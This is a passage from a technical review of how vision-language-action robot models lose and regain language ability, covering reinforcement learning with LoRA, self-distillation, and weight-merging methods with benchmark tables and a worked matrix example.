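| Before the series | 56.9 | – | 51.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

The similarity of the ten tasks can't explain why reinforcement learning forgot so little. All of them involve putting a black bowl on a plate, so practice on one could help with the others, but the imitation version forgot almost everything on the same tasks. There was hardly any forgetting left for EWC to prevent, so adding it only slowed learning, and final success with it was 66.1%.

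Hu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, LoRA and a large pretrained model are all necessary. A 12-million-parameter network trained the same way fell from 66.8% to 13.1%.

The evidence that LoRA is necessary is weaker, because they kept the same learning rate when they removed it. Training all the weights often requires a lower rate, and the final success rate of 7.3% suggests that training had damaged the model. In their own analysis, LoRA with a rank of 512 produced updates about as complex as those from full finetuning but only a tenth as large, and forgetting was 0.6 points. This suggests that smaller updates reduce forgetting, so a lower learning rate might have given full finetuning some of the same protection.

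These experiments show that a VLA can keep learning from its own attempts without losing earlier tasks, which imitation achieved only by replaying old data. They measured only robot skills, so they don't show what happens to the model's ability to answer questions.

One way to avoid further language loss at this stage is to train only the action expert and not the language backbone. Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, trained one layer of π0.5's action expert and matched the success of training every layer of both the expert and the backbone. A real robot arm succeeded in all 30 trials of each of three precise tasks. Since only the expert changed, the backbone would answer questions exactly as before. The model already succeeded 40–60% of the time on the simulated tasks before this training, which may be why training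 one layer was enough.

### Evidence on language

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, used reinforcement learning to train vision-language agents in four environments and found that the agents also got better at answering questions about images of those environments. This shows that learning to act can improve a model's answers, but the questions covered what the agents had practised and did not test general ability.

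SIMA 2's mixed scores after reinforcement learning and the small losses from Reinforcement World Model Learning suggest more directly that on-policy training can limit language loss in embodied settings. However, neither result isolates the effect of on-policy training as well as the text experiments do.

### Learning on-policy from demonstrations

Self-distillation combines demonstrations with on-policy training and needs no reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The teacher sees the question and a demonstrated answer, and the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. With $c$ for the demonstration, the basic loss is

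$$L = \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

In the drinking example, the teacher might infer from a demonstration with a glass that the user needs something to drink from. It could then raise the probability of both the glass and the mug, while ordinary imitation would raise only the glass's probability.

In a test of software tool use, demonstrations raised the teacher's accuracy from 42% to 100%. The teacher also stayed closer to the base model than ordinary finetuning did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 instead of 1.26. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B, which averaged 65.5 on six general tests before training.

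| Task | New task: base | New task: supervised | New task: self-distillation | General tests: supervised | General tests: self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation learned more and forgot much less than supervised finetuning on all three tasks. It took about four times as long to train, mainly because the student has to write an answer for every example.

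*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a similar method to programming problems. It reports that the method balances learning and forgetting better than GRPO does, based on tests of instruction following, open-ended requests and general knowledge.

All these self-distillation results come from text tasks, and the method may be hard to use on robots. The teacher has to pick up a new skill from a demonstration in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a three-billion-parameter model was too weak at this and learned less from self-distillation than from ordinary finetuning. Many robot backbones are about that size. Shenfeld and colleagues also had trouble using the method to make large changes to how a model writes, such as teaching it to reason step by step. A VLM that has never produced motor commands would need an even bigger change. Self-distillation therefore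 seems better suited to models that write their actions in words or numbers, because a demonstration in the prompt can at least show them the format.

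## Restoring language ability by merging weights

All the methods so far apply before or during robot training, but many published VLAs have already lost most of their language ability. Developers can often download the VLM that a VLA was trained from. Merging the weights of the two models may produce one that controls a robot like the VLA and answers questions like the VLM.

*Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) tried this with two VLAs from Physical Intelligence, π0.5 and π0-FAST. Both started from PaliGemma, an open VLM with three billion parameters. PaliGemma scored 53.8% on VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs. π0-FAST scored 9.9% and π0.5 scored 8.2%, even though π0.5 had been co-trained on general data. As with Qwen3-VL's near-zero POPE score after robot training, the low scores probably mean that the VLAs rarely gave a usable answer. When asked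 to caption an image, π0.5 sometimes repeated "Wood". *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found a similar collapse in π0, which scored near zero on language tasks and tended to repeat the fragment "increa".

### One coefficient for all the weights

Subtracting the base model's weights from the VLA's gives the task vector, which contains everything that robot training changed. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) showed that people can edit models by scaling such vectors and adding them to a model's weights. With $\theta$ for the weights and $\alpha$ for a mixing coefficient between 0 and 1,

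$$\tau = \theta_{\text{VLA}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\tau$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the VLA, and 0.5 gives their average. Aissi and colleagues tried several values with π0-FAST. The last column shows average success on three LIBERO suites (Spatial, Goal and Object).

| $\alpha$ | VQAv2 | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (PaliGemma) | 53.8 | 0 |
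| 0.3 | 32.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 21.7 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 15.3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 11.7 |
| 1 (π0-FAST) | 9.9 | 80.0 |

None of these mixtures is useful. At 0.9, the model has lost most of its robot skill and still answers questions no better than the VLA. Robot control needs precise movements, and shrinking every weight change by a tenth introduces small errors in every layer, which can add up to a missed grasp.

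Merging with a single coefficient can work when both models already control a robot. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) mixed the weights of a general robot policy with those of a copy finetuned on 50 to 100 demonstrations of a new task. In unfamiliar settings, the merged policy wiped a whiteboard in close to 80% of trials and put plates in a rack in more than 60%, while ordinary finetuning methods averaged 30% to 50%. The merged policy also did as well as the original on other robot tasks. Mixing only the language backbone's weights worked about as well as mixing all of them.

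PaliGemma can't control a robot, and its weights are far from those of the VLAs. Aissi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between corresponding weight matrices, which is 1 when two matrices differ only in scale. The similarity was 0.80 to 0.85 in the earliest layers and 0.65 to 0.70 in the deepest.

### One coefficient for each component

Aissi and colleagues therefore divide each layer's task vector into parts and scale each part separately. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 matrices, ordered from strongest to weakest. For a layer with weights $W$ and task vector $\Delta = W_{\text{VLA}} - W_{\text{base}}$,

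$$\Delta = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top, \qquad W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{base}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top$$

Component $k$ responds to the input pattern $v_k$, adds the output pattern $u_k$ and has strength $\sigma_k$. Each coefficient $\alpha_k$ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its base weights copy the input unchanged. Robot training adds

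$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & -0.1 \\ -0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two components have strengths of 0.8 and 0.2. Shrinking the stronger one to a quarter and keeping all of the weaker one gives

$$W_{\text{merged}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & -0.1 \\ -0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

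For example, questions about images might produce the input (1, 1) and robot tasks the input (1, −1). Given the image input, the base layer outputs (1, 1), the VLA's layer (1.8, 1.8) and the merged layer (1.2, 1.2), so merging undoes most of the change. Given the robot input, the merged layer outputs (1.2, −1.2), the same as the VLA's layer. A single coefficient would have to be 0.25 to restore the image output equally well, but the robot output would then be (1.05, −1.05), losing three quarters of the change made by robot training.

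### Learning the coefficients

Real layers don't separate language from action this neatly, so Aissi and colleagues learn the coefficients by gradient descent. Write $p_\alpha$ for the merged model's predictions. The loss has four terms:

$$L(\alpha) = \lambda_1 L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_2\,\text{KL}(p_\alpha \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) + \lambda_3 L_{\text{action}} + \lambda_4\,\text{KL}(p_\alpha \,\|\, p_{\text{VLA}})$$

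The first term is the next-token loss on captions that PaliGemma generated for images from LIBERO, and the second penalises departures from PaliGemma's token probabilities. The third is the loss on actions that the VLA predicted for LIBERO scenes, and the fourth penalises departures from the VLA's action distribution. Training used 5,000 captions and 5,000 action examples, with no human labels beyond the original demonstrations.

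Both source models stay frozen. For π0.5, training adjusts only 381,605 coefficients and takes about three hours on one H100 GPU. π0.5's action expert has no counterpart in PaliGemma, so the merged model uses it unchanged. Merging adds no computation when the robot runs, whereas TwinBrainVLA's second backbone does.

Aissi and colleagues removed one term at a time for π0.5. The ROUGE-L column gives the word-overlap score for captions.

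| Loss | ROUGE-L | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 29.5 | 93.3 |
| No text loss | 21.9 | 95.6 |
| No KL penalty towards PaliGemma | 7.9 | 94.1 |
| No action loss | 34.6 | 0 |
| No KL penalty towards the VLA | 31.2 | 71.5 |

Without the action loss, the robot fails completely, even with the penalty for departing from the VLA still in place. For π0.5, that penalty compares only the mean and variance of the action expert's predictions over 16 samples of random noise. A model could probably match both and still turn each sample into the wrong movement.

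Without the PaliGemma penalty, the captions were slightly worse than π0.5's. This result is harder to explain, because the text loss also pulls the model towards PaliGemma and has a hundred times the penalty's weight.

### How much ability returned

The table compares both VLAs before and after merging. The EQA questions concern scenes a robot might work in.

| Test | PaliGemma | π0.5 | π0.5 merged | π0-FAST | π0-FAST merged |
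|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 53.8 | 8.2 | 48.7 | 9.9 | 28.9 |
| Captions (ROUGE-L) | 33.6 | 9.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 18.6 |
| EQA, object state | 44.4 | 8.8 | 32.3 | 15.5 | 29.7 |
| EQA, spatial | 21.7 | 0 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 14.1 |
| EQA, attributes | 32.4 | 0 | 19.5 | 3.8 | 17.2 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 0 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 70.0 | 61.2 |
| LIBERO Goal | 0 | 90.0 | 88.1 | 82.0 | 73.1 |
| LIBERO Object | 0 | 96.0 | 93.3 | 88.0 | 79.8 |

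Merging recovered almost nine tenths of what π0.5 had lost on VQAv2, and its robot skill hardly changed. Most of the recovered ability must come from PaliGemma's weights. The model can't have learned it from the captions alone, because they describe simulated robot scenes and VQAv2 uses ordinary photographs. Because merging reintroduces PaliGemma's weights, the result doesn't show whether robot training had erased the ability or only suppressed it.

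A separate experiment supports using one coefficient per component. With only one per layer, merged π0.5 scored 38.2% on VQAv2 and succeeded on just 6.2%, 2.9% and 3.7% of tasks in the three LIBERO suites. The loss and the source models were the same, so the finer control must account for most of the difference in robot skill.

π0-FAST recovered less than half of its loss on VQAv2. Its merged version even scored below the plain mixture with $\alpha = 0.3$, though that mixture could no longer control a robot. Aissi and colleagues suggest that π0-FAST is harder to repair because it produces words and actions through the same output layer. This is plausible, since π0.5's backbone only has to supply features to an intact action expert, but they did not test it. The two VLAs also differ in their training. A fair test would merge two VLAs trained on the same data, one with an action expert and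 one without.

### Where the two abilities lie

The learned coefficients suggest that much of the harm to language comes from the strongest components of the weight changes, which the robot can do without. In π0.5, the average coefficient was zero for the 200 strongest components of each layer and rose to about 0.8 near the 1,050th. In π0-FAST, it started at about 0.1 and levelled off between 0.65 and 0.7. In both models, merging therefore removed most of the strongest components and kept much of the weaker ones.

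Aissi and colleagues also tested merges that kept only the strongest components of each layer and set the rest to zero. LIBERO success was 0% with 16 components, 64% with 256 and above 90% with 1,024. ROUGE-L was already about 30 with 16 components. They conclude that action skill is spread over many components, while the directions relevant to language are concentrated in a few.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is good. The caption scores don't support the second half, because a merge limited to 16 components is close to PaliGemma and should write good captions anyway. The learned coefficients are better evidence for the second half, but interpreting them is complicated. The full merge controlled the robot well with the 200 strongest components turned off, while the limited merge reached 64% using only the strongest 256. Apparently, different sets of components can support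 action skill.

Robot control also doesn't always need so many components. VLM2VLA learned to move an arm with a rank-16 update, although it wrote its actions as text and couldn't rotate the gripper. The wide spread in π0.5 and π0-FAST may result from how their developers trained them. A follow-up that would take little compute is to delete the 200 strongest components from every layer of π0.5, without learning any coefficients, and repeat the tests.

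### How far the result extends

Aissi and colleagues learned the coefficients from LIBERO data and also ran most of their robot tests on LIBERO, leaving out its suite of long tasks. On three kitchen tasks from RoboCasa, merging lowered average success from 51% to 45% for π0.5 and from 78% to 65% for π0-FAST. They don't say whether they learned new coefficients for these tasks, so the losses could be larger or smaller in an unfamiliar environment. They ran no trials on a real robot.

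The language tests cover captions and short answers. Mathematics, long explanations and multi-step reasoning may be harder to restore, because one early mistake can make the rest of an answer wrong. PaliGemma is also a small model with modest abilities, and merging is unlikely to give a robot much knowledge that its base model lacked. Nobody has yet shown that this method works on larger models.

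A developer could also keep PaliGemma alongside the VLA and use it to answer questions. This takes about 6 GB of extra memory and leaves both models unchanged. Merging would have a clearer advantage if the restored knowledge helped the robot act, for example by letting it follow instructions in a new language, but Aissi and colleagues did not test this.

### Restoring the image encoders

An earlier method returns only the image encoders to their original weights. Dey, Zaech and colleagues (2024), in *ReVLA*, found that OpenVLA's DINOv2 encoder had lost the features needed to estimate depth. They moved both of OpenVLA's encoders back towards their pretrained weights in ten steps, while the rest of the model continued to train on robot data:

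$$\theta_{\text{encoder}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{OpenVLA}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}$$

Here $\alpha$ rises by 0.1 every 10,000 training steps until it reaches 1, so this mixture, unlike the others, ends with the original encoder weights. The gradual change gives the language model time to adapt to the original encoders' features. A second version restores the original weights all at once before the same amount of training. The table gives success rates for picking up objects in simulation.

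| Version | Familiar can | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 17.7 | 16.2 |
| OpenVLA with the same extra training | 36.1 | 13.5 |
| Encoders restored at once | 54.4 | 28.7 |
| Encoders restored gradually | 60.0 | 27.8 |

Restoring the encoders roughly doubled success with unfamiliar objects, while extra training alone didn't improve it. The gradual schedule mattered much less. It raised the rate of successful grasps of unfamiliar objects from 49.5% to 57.9%, but didn't increase successful lifts. In another simulated test with varied lighting and backgrounds, the original OpenVLA did as well as the gradual version.

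These gains are in vision, and Dey and colleagues did not test whether the model could answer questions. The language model trained on robot data throughout, so there is little reason to expect its language ability to return. The method also needs 100,000 steps of robot training, far more than learning a set of mixing coefficients requires.

### Merging several robot skills

Merging can also combine VLAs that have learned different tasks, but simple averaging fails there too. In *MergeVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) finetuned a separate OpenVLA for each of four LIBERO suites. The four models averaged 76.5% on their own suites, but merging all their weights gave 0%. Merging only the parts that process images, while keeping a separate language model for each suite, gave 44.2%, so the worst conflicts in these models were in the language backbone. Their redesigned VLA reached 90.2% by selecting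 a different subset of the merged changes and a different final action layer for each task.

Weight differences can also transfer skills between VLAs. *CapVector* (Song, Zhao et al., 2026) subtracted the weights of an ordinarily finetuned VLA from those of one trained with an additional spatial objective, then added the difference to a pretrained model. After further finetuning on two-armed tasks, the resulting model succeeded 31.8% of the time, compared with 6.7% without the difference. When the difference was extracted from a larger set of tasks, the success rate was only 9.4%.

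Further training after merging can repair some of the remaining errors. In *GeoMerge-OPD*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) merged policies for a humanoid robot. The merged policy kept walking when it should have stood still and bent down to grasp an object, and it failed all ten trials of that task. Limiting how strongly a few directions dominated each policy's weight changes before merging led to three successes in ten trials. The merged policy then trained in simulation, with the original single-task policies correcting its actions, and succeeded in 26 of 30 trials across three tasks.

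The same approach might improve a model made by merging a VLM and a VLA. The model could train on robot tasks with the VLA as teacher and on question answering with the VLM as teacher. This would extend Aissi and colleagues' two KL penalties to situations and answers that the merged model produces itself.
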